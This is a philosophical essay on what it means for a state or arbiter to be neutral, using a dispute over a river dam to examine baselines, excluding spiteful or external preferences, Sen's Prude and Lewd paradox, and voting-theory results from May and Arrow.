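In another 1990 article, Sadurski replied to Raz that the two warring countries' own expectations had already set the baseline. Ethiopia and Somalia went to war with rational expectations about their military resources, including support from foreign allies and suppliers. If neither was counting on Uruguay, Uruguay doesn't hinder Somalia by sending nothing. Iwasa objects that rational expectations can vary in the same circumstances, because they depend on what people assume.

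The objection is weak against this example. It is hard to think of an assumption that would have justified Somalia in relying on a distant country with which it had no trade. Sadurski's proposal has a different weakness, because people can rationally expect favouritism. In a town where the judge takes bribes, a rich litigant may have good reason to expect to win. An honest new judge would upset his expectations, but nobody would accuse her of abandoning neutrality.

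Sadurski himself resists this kind of expectation when he writes about religion. One critic had argued that a school can't be neutral towards pupils who want religious instruction elsewhere, since letting them leave early encourages it and making them wait until the end of the day discourages it. Sadurski answers that pupils who take foreign-language classes outside school also have to wait, and this doesn't discourage them as long as they have reasonable time left afterwards. He suspects that critics who complain of hostility are measuring from traditional practices, which gave religion a favoured place in public life, when they should measure from "the baseline of a neutral attitude". But parents who grew up with those practices could rationally have expected them to continue, so they have a point if expectations fix the baseline. Using a neutral attitude to fix it instead is circular,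 because we wanted the baseline to tell us what a neutral attitude is.

The comparison with language classes is more helpful, but it shows only that the school treats religious pupils like other pupils, not that it affects them equally.

Sadurski uses another baseline for soldiers and prisoners. He thinks the state has a duty to give them opportunities to practise their religion because it has taken those opportunities away and should restore the situation that would otherwise have existed. This works well for a prison chaplain, but it doesn't help the arbiter much with the river, because she hasn't yet taken anything away from Anna or Ben.

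In wartime, what counts as neutral often depends on power. According to Sofianopoulos, a neutral country in international relations is one that the warring parties accept as neutral. Before December 1941, Germany tolerated American help to Britain and the Soviet Union because it didn't want to bring the United States into the war. Germany accepted this generous baseline out of prudence, and would presumably have held a weaker country to a stricter one.

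Referees offer a better model than belligerents. As Sofianopoulos notes, a referee who penalises a team, and so brings about its defeat, is still neutral. His job is to apply the rules of the game. If the teams have agreed to those rules, they have good reason to judge his neutrality by them and not by the score. So Raz's claim that there are never rational grounds for preferring one baseline to another seems too strong. Raz's argument is most persuasive when the parties have not accepted any common rules, or when they are disputing the rules themselves.

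### Narrow and comprehensive neutrality

Even with an agreed baseline, we would still need to know which kinds of help count. Raz distinguishes comprehensive neutrality from narrow neutrality. Comprehensive neutrality means helping or hindering the parties equally in everything relevant to their conflict. Narrow neutrality covers only the activities and resources they wouldn't want if there were no conflict, such as weapons. A country that sells weapons to only one side is neutral in neither sense. A country that keeps selling food to only one side can be narrowly neutral, because people need food in peacetime too, but it isn't comprehensively neutral, because the food also helps soldiers fight.

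Raz argues that the conflict in which liberals want the state to be neutral is comprehensive. It concerns people's ability to choose and successfully pursue conceptions of the good, which include ideals of a good society or a good world. Because the pursuit of a good life involves the whole of life, everything useful to this conflict is also part of it. A country that is neutral in a war might restrict weapons and treat food as irrelevant, but on this view a liberal state can't treat schools or roads that way.

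In his reply to Raz, Sadurski argued that we can identify the specific resources and protections that a conception of the good usually needs, and that others are more or less irrelevant to its competition with its rivals. People who disagree about banning obscene literature, for instance, can agree on where the conflict lies even if they can't agree on which policy would be neutral. He also imagined someone who can't become a priest because the state is militantly atheist. Extra opportunities in sport or foreign travel would hardly satisfy this person, but Sadurski thought the state could still consider only the resources he needs to become a priest, and be neutral about those.

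In *Neutrality of Law Towards Religion*, Sadurski argues that a state should be neutral between religion and atheism, but that it would be absurd to demand neutrality between religion and everything that isn't religion. Otherwise, the state would have to support a church every time it supported an opera.

Iwasa complains that Sadurski gives no concrete example of a state being neutral towards the would-be priest. If the state gives him some chance of becoming a priest, it prefers religious freedom to the atheist society that other people want, and it can't bring about both.

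Both of them are partly right. Sadurski has a good answer to the worry that neutrality would require the state to compare everything with everything. At the river, the arbiter can repair the road to Ben's house without doing anything for Anna, because Ben would want the road even if there were no dispute. A road to the dam site, however, would be part of the conflict. After setting aside everything outside the conflict, she still has to decide on the permit, which is no easier to share than before. Iwasa's example has the same structure. The would-be priest's case seems manageable as long as we consider only what he needs, but his plan conflicts directly with that of someone who wants a society without priests.

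### Equal distance

Iwasa argues that even narrow neutrality is almost impossible. He assumes that there is only one conception of the good, that it is measurable, and that people want different amounts of it and dislike getting more or less than they want. If A wants −4 and B wants 6, the state can be neutral by providing 1, which is 5 away from each of them. But if a third citizen, C, wants 1, providing that amount favours C, and no other amount is equally far from all three. Since real states have many more than three citizens, Iwasa concludes that the chance of finding a neutral amount is almost zero.

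The arithmetic is correct, and a third opinion makes equal distance impossible wherever it falls, not just when it falls in the middle, as in his example. An amount *x* is equally far from A and B only if |*x* + 4| = |*x* − 6|, so *x* must be 1. For C to be equally far from 1, C would have to want −4 or 6, as A and B already do.

Iwasa also says that the state could come close to neutrality by moving far from everybody, for example to 1,000, although nobody wants that much. The distances from A, B and C would then be 1,004, 994 and 999. The largest is about 1% more than the smallest, but the gap between them is 10. At the original amount of 1, the distances are 5, 5 and 0, so the largest gap is 5. Whether moving to 1,000 makes the state more neutral depends on whether one compares ratios or differences, and Iwasa gives no reason for choosing ratios.

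If policy also varies in a second dimension, where A and B want 0 and C wants 1, equal distance is possible again but unattractive. A policy of 1 in the first dimension and −12 in the second is exactly 13 away from all three. A policy of 1 and 0 is 5 away from A, 5 away from B and only 1 away from C. If they care only about how close the policy comes to what they want, all three would choose the second policy, despite its unequal distances.

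Helping people equally also differs from leaving them equally far from what they want. Iwasa compares how far people end up from what they want, and his calculation has no baseline. Suppose the state now provides 10, so that A, B and C are 14, 4 and 9 away from what they want. Reducing the amount to 6 brings each of them 4 closer, which helps them equally but doesn't make them equally satisfied. If the state now provides 3, however, any change would affect A and B unequally, so the only way to have the same effect on both is to leave the amount at 3.

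The example shows that there will hardly ever be a policy that satisfies everybody equally, which is a serious problem for anyone who understands neutrality as equal success. But a state can sometimes help everyone equally when they all want change in the same direction. When they want change in opposite directions, as Anna and Ben do, it can affect them equally only by staying at the baseline.

The arithmetic shows even less about the other senses of neutrality. An official might choose 1 because it is the cheapest amount to provide, without judging whose view is better. She might also give A, B and C the same budget and let each buy what they can, in the spirit of the equal help that Patten recommends. Neither policy depends on finding a point equally far from everyone, just as a football referee can be neutral without trying to stand equally far from victory for both teams. The arithmetic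 therefore doesn't justify Iwasa's dismissal of Rawls's and Dworkin's notions of neutrality as mere rhetoric.

### Inaction, the status quo and compromise

Delay helps Anna only if Ben needs a permit. If he owns both banks and the law lets him build, he will build while the arbiter hesitates, and Anna will be in the position of the weaker child. Montefiore thought that someone can be neutral while knowing that her neutrality will favour one side, provided she doesn't choose it for that reason. This protects the arbiter from a charge of bad faith, but the loser may not care about her motives. Iwasa argues that a state can't solve the problem by doing as little as possible, because that would favour people with a libertarian view of the state, and because not helping is sometimes non-neutral.

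An arbiter who wants to protect the status quo may therefore have to act, and she also has to say which status quo she means. Imagine a mill weir stood on the river for two hundred years and Anna's friends removed it last spring. Anna will compare the new dam with the river as it is today, while Ben will compare it with the river with the weir in place and say that the dam would only restore the valley to something like its normal condition. If an upstream town is slowly draining the river, they may also disagree about whether to compare the dam with the river today or with the dry bed the valley will have in thirty years.

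A compromise over the size of the dam can't make Anna and Ben equally successful. If *s* is the dam's size as a fraction of what Ben wants, he succeeds to the degree *s*, while Anna succeeds completely at *s* = 0 and fails completely at any larger size. The arbiter can come closest to equality by choosing a tiny dam, which is useless to Ben and still ruins the river for Anna. Like the policy of providing 1,000, this treats them almost equally by giving neither what they want.

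Compromise works better if Anna's aim can be partly met. If she cares about how many miles of river stay wild, and Ben cares about how many households have power, the arbiter can look for a site that serves both tolerably. The arbiter would still need a way to compare miles of wild river with households with power before calling the result equal.

Choosing a baseline does give neutrality of effect a definite meaning. If the arbiter measures from the river as it is today, refusing the permit is neutral. If she measures from a legal right to build, letting Ben go ahead is neutral. If she measures from an even chance for each of them, only the coin toss is neutral. So when two plans directly conflict, whoever chooses the baseline has largely decided who will win.

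This can still be useful, because if an authority fixes the baseline before anyone knows who will benefit from it, a later arbiter will find it harder to help her friends. It can achieve more in conflicts over scarce resources, since several ways of dividing the water may improve on the baseline equally for both farmers.

Sadurski thinks that people who argue about neutrality mostly disagree about why the state should be neutral, and that they have to settle this before they can say what neutrality requires. If so, the purpose of neutrality might give us a reason to choose one baseline over another. An arbiter who mainly wants to keep the peace has a reason to respect what Anna and Ben expected. One who wants an even contest has a reason to correct for Ben's money. Waldron (1998), in *Neutrality, Political*, suggests that liberals should perhaps accept that their neutrality is quite superficial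 compared with their value commitments, and those commitments seem to affect the choice of a baseline. Suppose the arbiter decides that the valley's existing water law is the right baseline, and that under this law the river stays as it is. She can then truthfully tell Ben that she was neutral, given the law, but he may have been objecting to the law itself.

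## Aims directed against other people

Ben would want the dam even if Anna moved away, but Carla wants whatever Anna doesn't. Suppose the arbiter lets the three of them vote between the dam and the wild river. Carla always votes against Anna's choice, so their votes cancel and Ben decides. Although Anna has one vote like everybody else, it can never change the result.

An arbiter who cares about Anna as much as about the others should be uneasy about this, because Anna's chances now depend partly on whether her neighbours like her, which has nothing to do with the river. But an arbiter who ignores Carla's vote takes a side. Carla may care about the outcome more than anyone, and she can complain that the arbiter promised to treat every aim alike and then decided that hers was the wrong sort.

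Utilitarians, who hold that the right policy is the one that produces the most total welfare, have long faced this problem. Many measure welfare by how far people's preferences are satisfied, so they have to decide whether to include preferences like Carla's. Most would start by correcting for mistakes, although some malice doesn't rest on a mistake. If Carla hates Anna because she wrongly thinks Anna poisoned her sheep, the arbiter can ask what Carla would want if she knew the facts. Carla can hardly object to this, since she presumably doesn't want to hate the wrong person.

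### Counting every desire

In *Ethical theory and utilitarianism*, Hare excludes no desire that survives this correction. He asks the person making a moral decision to imagine being in each affected person's situation, with that person's desires, and to prescribe whatever would satisfy those desires as far as possible. Hare regards an ideal as a kind of desire, so her own ideals count only when she considers herself as one of the people affected, and then no more than anyone else's. She therefore considers how strongly people hold an aim, not whether it is admirable. Hare's method is about as close as a utilitarian can come to giving every aim equal concern.

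It also leads to what Hare calls the problem of the fanatic, a person whose ideals are so intense that they outweigh everything other people would lose. His example is a Nazi who wants not to have Jews around. Hare accepts that if this desire were strong enough to outweigh all the suffering it would cause, his theory would require us to satisfy it, but he thinks it obvious that no actual Nazi had a desire that strong. He is similarly unworried about sadists, because the victim normally suffers more than the sadist enjoys, one can often cure the sadist or find him a substitute pleasure, and letting him have his way would have enormous side effects.

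But the desires needn't be intense if enough people share them. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, points out that with enough Nazis and few enough Jews, persecution would increase total welfare. Even if each victim loses 10,000 times as much welfare as each persecutor gains, the gains of ten million people with a mild dislike outweigh the losses of any minority of fewer than a thousand. The economist John Harsanyi, himself a utilitarian, made the same point against Hare in 1988.

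To answer cases where the fanatic isn't outweighed, Hare distinguishes two levels of moral thinking. At one level, people follow fairly simple principles from their upbringing and feel great repugnance at breaking them. At the other, someone with unlimited time and complete knowledge of the facts works out what is best in a particular case. Our horror at satisfying the Nazi belongs to the first level, and Hare says we acquired it for cases we are likely to meet, so it isn't evidence about imaginary ones. On this view, a human arbiter should probably follow a rule against indulging spite, because she would often miscalculate if she tried to weigh it. An arbiter who never miscalculated would have no such reason to protect the minority.

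Chang replies that Hare has shown only that our intuitions about strange cases might be wrong. After thinking it over, we may still conclude that a persecutor's satisfaction is no reason to persecute. Chang also gives ordinary cases, such as immigration restrictions and laws that discriminate by race. If the other arguments about such a law are evenly balanced, the satisfaction of people who dislike foreigners could decide the matter. Carla is more like these people than like the fanatic, since her dislike matters only because Anna and Ben are otherwise so evenly matched.

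Ignoring the content of people's desires also has moral implications. Chang describes the economist Amartya Sen's comparison of two societies, each with two people. In one, the government takes some of the richer person's wealth and gives it to the poorer person. In the other, the government lets the richer person be tortured by the poorer person, who enjoys doing it. Sen stipulates that each person ends up with the same level of welfare in both societies. Anyone who looks only at levels of welfare must therefore call the two societies equally good, and few people think that judgment is neutral about torture.

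### Excluding malice

Harsanyi would exclude "antisocial" preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice, altogether. Utilitarian obligations, he argues, rest on general goodwill towards other people, and no amount of goodwill towards one person could oblige me to help him hurt another out of malice. The malicious person still belongs to the moral community, "but not with his whole personality". This gives the arbiter a decent reply to Carla. The arbiter will count Carla's interest in cheap electricity and a dry cellar exactly as she counts Anna's, but she will not count Carla's wish to see Anna lose.

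It is hard to say which wishes are antisocial. Resentment is on Harsanyi's list, but people sometimes have good reason for it. If Anna really did divert the stream that watered Carla's farm, Carla may think it unjust for Anna to have the river as she likes it. An arbiter who excludes this as resentment, without asking what happened to the stream, does not treat Carla very well. But to find out whether the resentment is justified, the arbiter needs a view about what Anna owed Carla. Harsanyi was aware of the problem. In a note, he mentions the philosopher Leonard Nelson, who held that we need respect only people's legitimate interests, and regrets that Nelson gave no clear criterion for identifying them.

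A test of ill will also misses some people who want to control others. An inquisitor may want to suppress a sect because he loves its members and fears for their souls. His goodwill would satisfy Harsanyi, even though the sect's members would probably prefer a malicious neighbour who left them alone.

### Excluding preferences about other people

Dworkin would exclude the inquisitor's preference as external. He called a preference external if it is about what other people have or do, and personal if it is about what one has or does oneself. Chang quotes his example of a state law school that excludes black students. A white applicant may favour the policy for a personal reason, that it improves his own chances of a place, or for an external one, that he despises black people and dislikes mixed company. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Dworkin argued that the only defensible form of utilitarianism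 would ignore external preferences, because including them was a kind of double counting. *Preference*, in the Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy, gives the example that my wish to be rich should count, as should yours, but my wish that you be poor should not.

It isn't obvious what gets counted twice. Carla has one preference about the river, and a utilitarian who includes it has counted it once. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that ignoring such a preference would be undercounting, since people with external preferences would then have less influence than people without them. Chang agrees that counting external preferences looks like double counting only to someone who has already decided that they shouldn't count. In *A Matter of Principle* (1985), Dworkin said that he had meant the phrase "double counting" to summarise his argument, not to make it.

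Dworkin restated the argument there in terms of consistency. A Nazi prefers that Aryans have more of their preferences satisfied than Jews, just because of who they are. Under utilitarianism, everyone's preferences have equal weight, which implies that the theory behind the Nazi's preference is false. Dworkin concluded that a utilitarian can't treat this preference as neutrally as a taste in music.

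Chang thinks "contradiction" is too strong a word for what Dworkin finds here. A utilitarian can believe that a theory is false, try to talk people out of it, and still count their wish to see it put into practice. It would be odd, but not illogical, for her to sacrifice some people's personal interests to opinions she thinks mistaken and to make policy rather like a pollster. Dworkin's argument also excludes much more than Nazism. If utilitarians must disregard every preference that comes from a rival moral theory, they must also disregard the wishes of people who follow Rawls.

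Dworkin meant the filter to remove altruistic preferences as well as contemptuous ones. Chang imagines a white man who bears black people no ill will but takes more pleasure in the success of other whites. If the arbiter counted such sympathies, people with many friends would do better than people with few. Harsanyi at first counted people's special concern for family and friends among their personal preferences, but by 1988 he agreed with Dworkin that utilitarians should leave out all external preferences, including altruistic ones.

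Dworkin went further and excluded personal preferences that depend on external ones. On his view, a utilitarian should ignore even a person's preference to consume less so that others can have more. Chang thinks this goes too far, because it would imply that the satisfaction environmentalists take in recycling is no benefit, and that a planner has some reason to make them recycle less. He therefore amends the filter so that the arbiter counts what a person wants for her own life, even when her moral and political beliefs shape it, but not her wish to impose those beliefs on others. If someone finds pornography degrading, the arbiter should count her wish not to encounter it in the street, but not her wish that nobody read it at home.

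With this amendment, the filter still excludes Carla, as the arbiter hoped, but it also excludes Anna. She wants the river to stay wild whether or not anyone benefits, which amounts to wanting other people not to build on it, so her preference is external. Ben's is external too, if he wants the dam for the sake of the valley's households. That leaves the households' own wish for electricity and whatever people want from the river for themselves, such as fishing and swimming. The arbiter may well find that the dam wins easily. Anna will object that she asked for a judgement about the river, and the arbiter only considered what people want for themselves. The arbiter could weigh the value of wilderness directly, rather than as anyone's preference, but then she would be making the kind of judgement that neutrality was supposed to spare her.

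In practice, as Dworkin recognised, a democracy can't separate the personal from the external parts of its citizens' votes, since Carla's ballot looks the same as Ben's. He proposed giving people rights, such as free expression and free choice in sexual relations, that protect them against the decisions most likely to come from external preferences. These rights protect Anna if the valley votes to ban her newsletter, but the arbiter can't use them to work out which votes about the river were spiteful.

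### The Prude and the Lewd

Protecting people from each other's preferences can also produce results that nobody wants. Sen (1970) proved a theorem about this in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*. He starts from the idea that some matters are a person's own business. For example, you should be free to sleep on your back or your belly, even if most of the community cares which you do.

Amartya Sen's example concerns a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, Prude and Lewd. The book can go to Prude, to Lewd or to nobody.

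| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

A passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) explains these unusual tastes. Lewd would enjoy reading the book but would enjoy corrupting Prude even more. Prude would hate reading it but thinks it less dangerous in his own hands than in Lewd's.

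Suppose society respects each person's own sphere and also follows the Pareto principle, which holds that if everybody prefers one outcome to another, the first is better.

1. "Lewd reads it" and "nobody reads it" differ only in what Lewd reads. He would rather read it, so "Lewd reads it" is better than "nobody reads it".
2. "Nobody reads it" and "Prude reads it" differ only in what Prude reads. He would rather not, so "nobody reads it" is better than "Prude reads it".
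3. Both of them prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so by the Pareto principle it is better.

Each outcome is worse than one of the others, so there is no best outcome to choose. The theorem is that no rule can avoid this for every possible set of preferences if it respects unanimous preferences and lets even two people each decide one matter of their own. The problem arises here because Prude and Lewd each care about what the other reads. If each cared only about what he read himself, Lewd could have the book, Prude could go without, and neither would want anything different.

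An arbiter who used Dworkin's filter would give the book to Lewd, since only he personally wants to read it. Her decision would protect each man from the other's meddling, but it would leave both less satisfied, because both would rather she gave the book to Prude. Sen concludes that the Pareto principle is unacceptable as a universal rule, because the reasons behind a unanimous preference can matter.

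The philosopher Allan Gibbard replied that people can give up their rights. If Prude and Lewd both want Prude to have the book, they can agree by contract that Prude will read it and Lewd will not. Freedom of contract is a liberal value, so Gibbard sees nothing illiberal in the result, and the conflict with the Pareto principle disappears.

Chang defends Gibbard against several of Sen's objections to this reply. Sen objects that Lewd can't be sure Prude will read the book once he has it. Chang answers that this is a problem of enforcement and doesn't show that the exchange would be bad if it took place. Sen also complains that Gibbard always sacrifices personal rights and never the Pareto principle. Chang replies that Prude is giving up his wish not to read the book for the sake of his own stronger wish about Lewd, and that it would be paternalistic to stop him.

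Sen's best objection is that Prude and Lewd may refuse the exchange because they believe in minding their own business, even though both would be happier with it. Chang replies that they then don't unanimously prefer the exchange, all things considered, so the Pareto principle doesn't require it. This seems right if the principle is about what people would choose, but Sen wants to apply it to how happy they would be. Even then, it is hard to see why anyone should insist on an exchange that both of them have turned down.

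Gibbard's reply makes respect for personal spheres compatible with respect for unanimity, provided that people know which rights they can trade. It also means that the arbiter needs to filter out external preferences only when the people concerned disagree about the outcome, as Anna and Carla always will about the river.

### Patten's exclusion argument

Patten himself excludes from neutral treatment any conception of the good that is hostile to other people's self-determination. He argues that a person who demanded neutral treatment for such a conception would contradict himself. The person would be saying that the state wrongs him if it doesn't respect his fair opportunity, and that the state should do so by denying the same opportunity to others.

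This helps distinguish Carla from Ben. If Ben wins, one of Anna's plans fails, but a fair opportunity never guaranteed success, and she can go on to defend another river. Carla wants all of Anna's plans to fail. If the arbiter gave Carla's aim as much help as other people's, Anna would have less opportunity than anyone else in the valley, as the vote showed.

Whether Carla contradicts herself depends on what she says to the arbiter. If she says that everyone has an equal claim to pursue their own aims, Patten can fairly ask why Anna doesn't have one. But she might not say this. A theocrat may ask the state to support his church because its teaching is true, without mentioning opportunities. Someone else may claim a fair opportunity only for members of his own nation. A third person may want help without having a theory about who deserves it. These people may be wrong or selfish, but they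 aren't inconsistent, because none of them has claimed a right that he would have to extend to his victims.

Patten doesn't need the contradiction. If the state should be neutral because everyone should have a fair opportunity for self-determination, that rationale gives the state no reason to help anyone take that opportunity away. This applies to the theocrat whatever he has or hasn't claimed. But the argument depends on the state's own principle, which the theocrat doesn't share. Patten can accept this, since he never said his starting point was neutral.

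In a footnote, Patten considers excluding some other conceptions of the good. Suppose some are so bad that the people who hold them are better off failing, even if they can't find anything better to live for. Self-determination would then have no value for these people, and a theory based on its value could exclude their conceptions too. Perhaps a life spent thwarting Anna is like that. But an arbiter who said so would be judging how good Carla's way of life is, and a perfectionist would readily make the same kind of judgment in the other cases.

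### The paradox of tolerance

Karl Popper gave a different reason for limiting tolerance in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He argued that if a society tolerates even people who are out to destroy tolerance, they may succeed. He didn't want to suppress intolerant opinions as long as argument and public opinion could keep them in check, but he claimed a right to suppress them, by force if necessary, if their followers refused to argue and turned to violence.

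Popper's argument applies to people who never claimed a right to tolerance, because it depends on what they are likely to do, not on whether they are consistent. For the same reason, it doesn't justify excluding harmless people, such as one woman with a grudge against Anna, who doesn't threaten the valley's institutions.

Some critics say that refusing to tolerate the intolerant is itself just as intolerant. Rainer Forst, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's article on toleration, answers that this confuses rejecting the norm of toleration with refusing to tolerate its rejection. The distinction is fair only if the limits of toleration aren't arbitrary. Forst thinks that those who draw them must rely on reasons everyone affected could share, and must claim nothing for themselves that they deny to others. This improves on Patten's contradiction because it applies to the theocrat even if he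 has claimed nothing, since he wants power over other people on the basis of a faith they could reasonably reject. He may reply that he never agreed to offer them reasons they could share, and Forst would have to argue that he owes them such reasons anyway.

Liberal Currents' *Defending Neutrality* follows Gaus in trying to limit neutrality by culpability. Its example of an innocent belief is that of the Amish, who drive unlit buggies on busy roads. The essay argues that, given their upbringing, one can't say they should know better. Nazis should, it argues, so the state owes their views no neutrality. But for a Nazi who holds his beliefs conscientiously, the essay changes the test from culpability to conduct. The state should stop him if he uses violence or manipulation, and otherwise must tolerate him.

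A test of conduct is probably a good rule for deciding whom to restrain. But Carla has done nothing that needs restraining. She attended the hearing, spoke politely and asked for the dam. The arbiter can tolerate her completely but must still decide whether her wish is a reason to build it. Popper's paradox is mostly about what intolerant people may say and do, and a society can allow them to say almost anything without giving their aims any weight in its decisions.

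### Which interests belong to whom

All these filters let the arbiter ignore Carla's wish because Anna's success or failure is Anna's business. Carla can dispute this by saying that she wants something for herself, the pleasure of watching Anna lose. Chang notes that Dworkin never defines the "goods" that personal preferences are about, and that if they include the satisfaction of external preferences, every external preference can be redescribed as a personal one. To distinguish the two kinds of preference, Dworkin needs a narrower list of what can count as part of a person's own share.

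Sen's liberty needs a similar list. Besides sleeping positions, he mentions the colour of your walls, which should be up to you even if most people would prefer them white. This is easy to accept for bedroom walls. But if the walls face the street, a neighbour can say she only wants a pleasant view from her own window. Whether she is meddling depends on whether the view belongs to her or the wall belongs to you.

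The same question arises at the river. If Ben owns the water and both banks, Anna's wish is a preference about what someone else does with his property, and Dworkin's filter would exclude it. If the river belongs to everyone in the valley, Ben's dam would take away something partly hers, and at least some of her objection is personal. Her reasons for wanting the river wild are the same in both cases. Similarly, if Anna did take Carla's water, Carla has a claim to compensation, and her interest in what Anna gets is no longer just spite.

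The arbiter can therefore discount aims directed against other people only if she already has a view about what each person is entitled to. Most people in a liberal society would agree with her about bodies, bedrooms and books. But Anna and Ben disagree about whose river it is, and she can't use the filter to settle that, because she needs to know whose river it is before she can apply the filter.

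## Decision rules that give every value an equal say

The arbiter could set aside what each person is entitled to and look only at what each of them wants. She would design a rule that turns everyone's views into a decision without favouring anyone. *Voting Theory and Fair Division* (Pacuit 2012) describes two conditions that voting theorists use for this. Anonymity means that the voters' names don't matter, so if Anna and Ben exchange ballots, the result stays the same. Theorists call the second condition "neutrality", though "option neutrality" is clearer. It means that the options' names don't matter, so if everyone who wanted the dam now wants the wild river, and vice versa, the result switches too.

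These conditions are weak, since a rule that declared every vote a tie would satisfy both. In *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, May (1952) proved that majority voting is the only rule for choosing between two options that satisfies them along with two further conditions. The first is that the rule must give exactly one result for every set of votes, where a tie counts as a result. The second, positive responsiveness, is that if the dam is winning or tied and one person's vote shifts in its favour, the dam must win.

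The proof starts from anonymity, which means that only the number of votes on each side can matter. If the numbers are equal, exchanging the options leaves them equal, so the result must stay the same. But option neutrality requires the exchange to reverse the result, and only a tie is unchanged when reversed. By positive responsiveness, one more vote for either side then breaks the tie in its favor, and further votes for that side can't undo the victory.

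Hansen (2009) gives rules that each break just one of May's conditions. Counting one person's vote twice breaks anonymity. Requiring a two-thirds majority for the dam breaks option neutrality, and doing nothing unless the vote is unanimous breaks positive responsiveness. So if the arbiter accepts May's conditions, she has to approve the dam, and she can't ask why Carla voted for it.

### Two people who want opposite things

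Without Carla, the vote is tied, and the arbiter may want a rule that avoids ties. No such rule can satisfy both conditions unless it uses chance. Suppose a rule always names exactly one winner and picks the wild river when Anna wants the river wild and Ben wants the dam.

1. Exchange the people. Now Anna wants the dam and Ben wants the river wild. By anonymity, the river still wins.
2. Go back to the start and exchange the options instead. Again Anna wants the dam and Ben wants the river wild. By option neutrality, the dam now wins.
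3. Both exchanges lead to the same situation, so the rule would have to pick the river and the dam at once.

The same argument works, with the names reversed, if the rule picks the dam at the start.

The proof assumes that the rule depends only on who wants what. If the arbiter also knew that Ben's reasons were better, or that he needed the power badly, the two sides would no longer be symmetrical and she could choose between them.

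Feys (2026), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking*, proves a general version for elections, tournaments and other rankings. If two competitors are interchangeable in everything a rule takes into account, the rule can't rank one above the other without depending on their names. His example is the 2010 Wimbledon match between John Isner and Nicolas Mahut, which ended 70–68 in the final set. Wimbledon later introduced a short playoff at 12–12, which Feys thinks only moved the arbitrariness elsewhere. This criticism is a little harsh, because the playoff does test who is better at tennis.

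*The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (2020) proves a result of the economist Hervé Moulin about when a rule can satisfy both conditions and still name a single winner. Such a rule exists unless the number of options equals a divisor of the number of people greater than 1, or a sum of such divisors, with repeats allowed. With two people, no such rule exists for two options, because 2 is a divisor of 2, but one does exist for three options, because no sum of 2s makes 3.

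Suppose the third option at the river is a quarry. Anna prefers the wild river to the dam, Ben prefers the dam to the wild river, and both rank the quarry last. The river and the dam are in symmetrical positions, so this rule can't pick either of them and has to pick the quarry. An arbiter who insists on both symmetry and a definite answer can get them, but no one would say the result shows equal concern for Anna and Ben.

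### Ties, coins and the status quo

In practice, people give up one of the conditions when they have to break a tie. *Regret-free truth-telling voting rules* (2022) quotes Moulin as recommending that both conditions be kept when a rule may return several winners, and that one be dropped only when it must return a single winner without using chance. A committee drops anonymity when it gives its chair a casting vote, and option neutrality when it keeps the existing arrangement unless a majority wants to change it.

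The arbiter might defend a bias towards the existing river by pointing out that the valley can dam a wild river later but can't easily restore a dammed one. This is a good reason, but it relies on facts about rivers and dams, so she could not give it if she had promised to treat the options as interchangeable.

A lottery lets her keep both conditions. *A voting theory primer for rationalists* states them in terms of probabilities, so that swapping the ballots leaves each option's chance unchanged. Swapping the people leads to the same situation as swapping the options, so the river and the dam must have equal chances. A fair coin is therefore the only lottery that satisfies both conditions for two people.

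With Carla back, the arbiter can choose between two lotteries. Tossing a fair coin still gives everyone the same chance of success, while drawing one of the three ballots at random gives everyone the same chance of deciding, and the dam then wins two times out of three. Both lotteries satisfy anonymity and option neutrality. Ben would object that the coin ignores how many people want the dam, and Anna would object that drawing ballots gives her worse odds just because Carla dislikes her.

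Whether an equal chance amounts to equal concern depends partly on when one asks. Neither Anna nor Ben has an advantage before the toss, but afterwards one of them has everything. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, make a similar point about voting by lottery, whose virtues may look less compelling once an option that almost everybody rejected has won. The loser of the toss can at least say that nobody judged her aim to be worth less, which consoles some people.

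But concern for a person usually involves finding out what would help them. Suppose the river could have a small water intake that Anna wouldn't mind and Ben would find slightly useful. An arbiter who cared about Ben would put "wild river with an intake" on one side of the coin instead of "fully wild river". Ben would then get something even if he lost, and Anna would be no worse off. But the coin toss would be just as fair if the arbiter never looked for this option. Tossing a coin seems a reasonable way to end a dispute only after the arbiter has run out of other ways to help both people.

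### Three or more options

With more than two options, May's conditions no longer single out one rule. Hansen quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow, who observed that many methods satisfy them, including plurality voting, where the option with the most first places wins, and scoring options by their rank. These methods can disagree. Suppose nine villagers vote as follows:

| Number of villagers | First | Second | Third |
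|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Dam | Intake | Fully wild river |
| 3 | Fully wild river | Intake | Dam |
| 2 | Intake | Fully wild river | Dam |

The dam wins under plurality voting, with four first places. If each first place is worth two points and each second place one, the intake wins with 11 points to 8 for each of the others. Both rules treat all villagers alike and all options alike, so the arbiter needs some other reason to choose between the rules.

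Comparing the options two at a time doesn't always help. Suppose Carla gives up her grudge and now ranks the quarry first, then the wild river, then the dam. Anna ranks the river first, then the dam, then the quarry, and Ben ranks the dam first, then the quarry, then the river. Different majorities prefer the river to the dam, the dam to the quarry, and the quarry to the river. Whatever the arbiter chooses, two of the three people would prefer the same alternative.

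Arrow proved that this kind of trouble is general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, no method of combining the preferences of two or more people over three or more options can satisfy five plausible conditions. In plain words, they are these:

- The method works for every combination of individual rankings.
- It produces a proper collective ranking, without cycles like the one above.
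- It respects unanimous preferences (the Pareto principle from Sen's theorem).
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

Arrow's theorem shows that every method of voting lacks at least one of these properties, not that every method is unfair. Many people would give up the fourth, which prevents the arbiter from using any information about how strongly people feel. Rankings contain little of that information anyway. Ben's ranking shows that he prefers the intake to the fully wild river, but not that he hardly cares about the difference. The arbiter could learn more by asking everyone for scores.

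### Equal say

Scores bring a new problem, because Anna may mark out of 10 and Ben out of 100. If the arbiter added the numbers, Ben's scores would usually outweigh Anna's. She could tell them to use the same scale, but she still wouldn't know whether Anna's 10 stands for as strong a feeling as Ben's.

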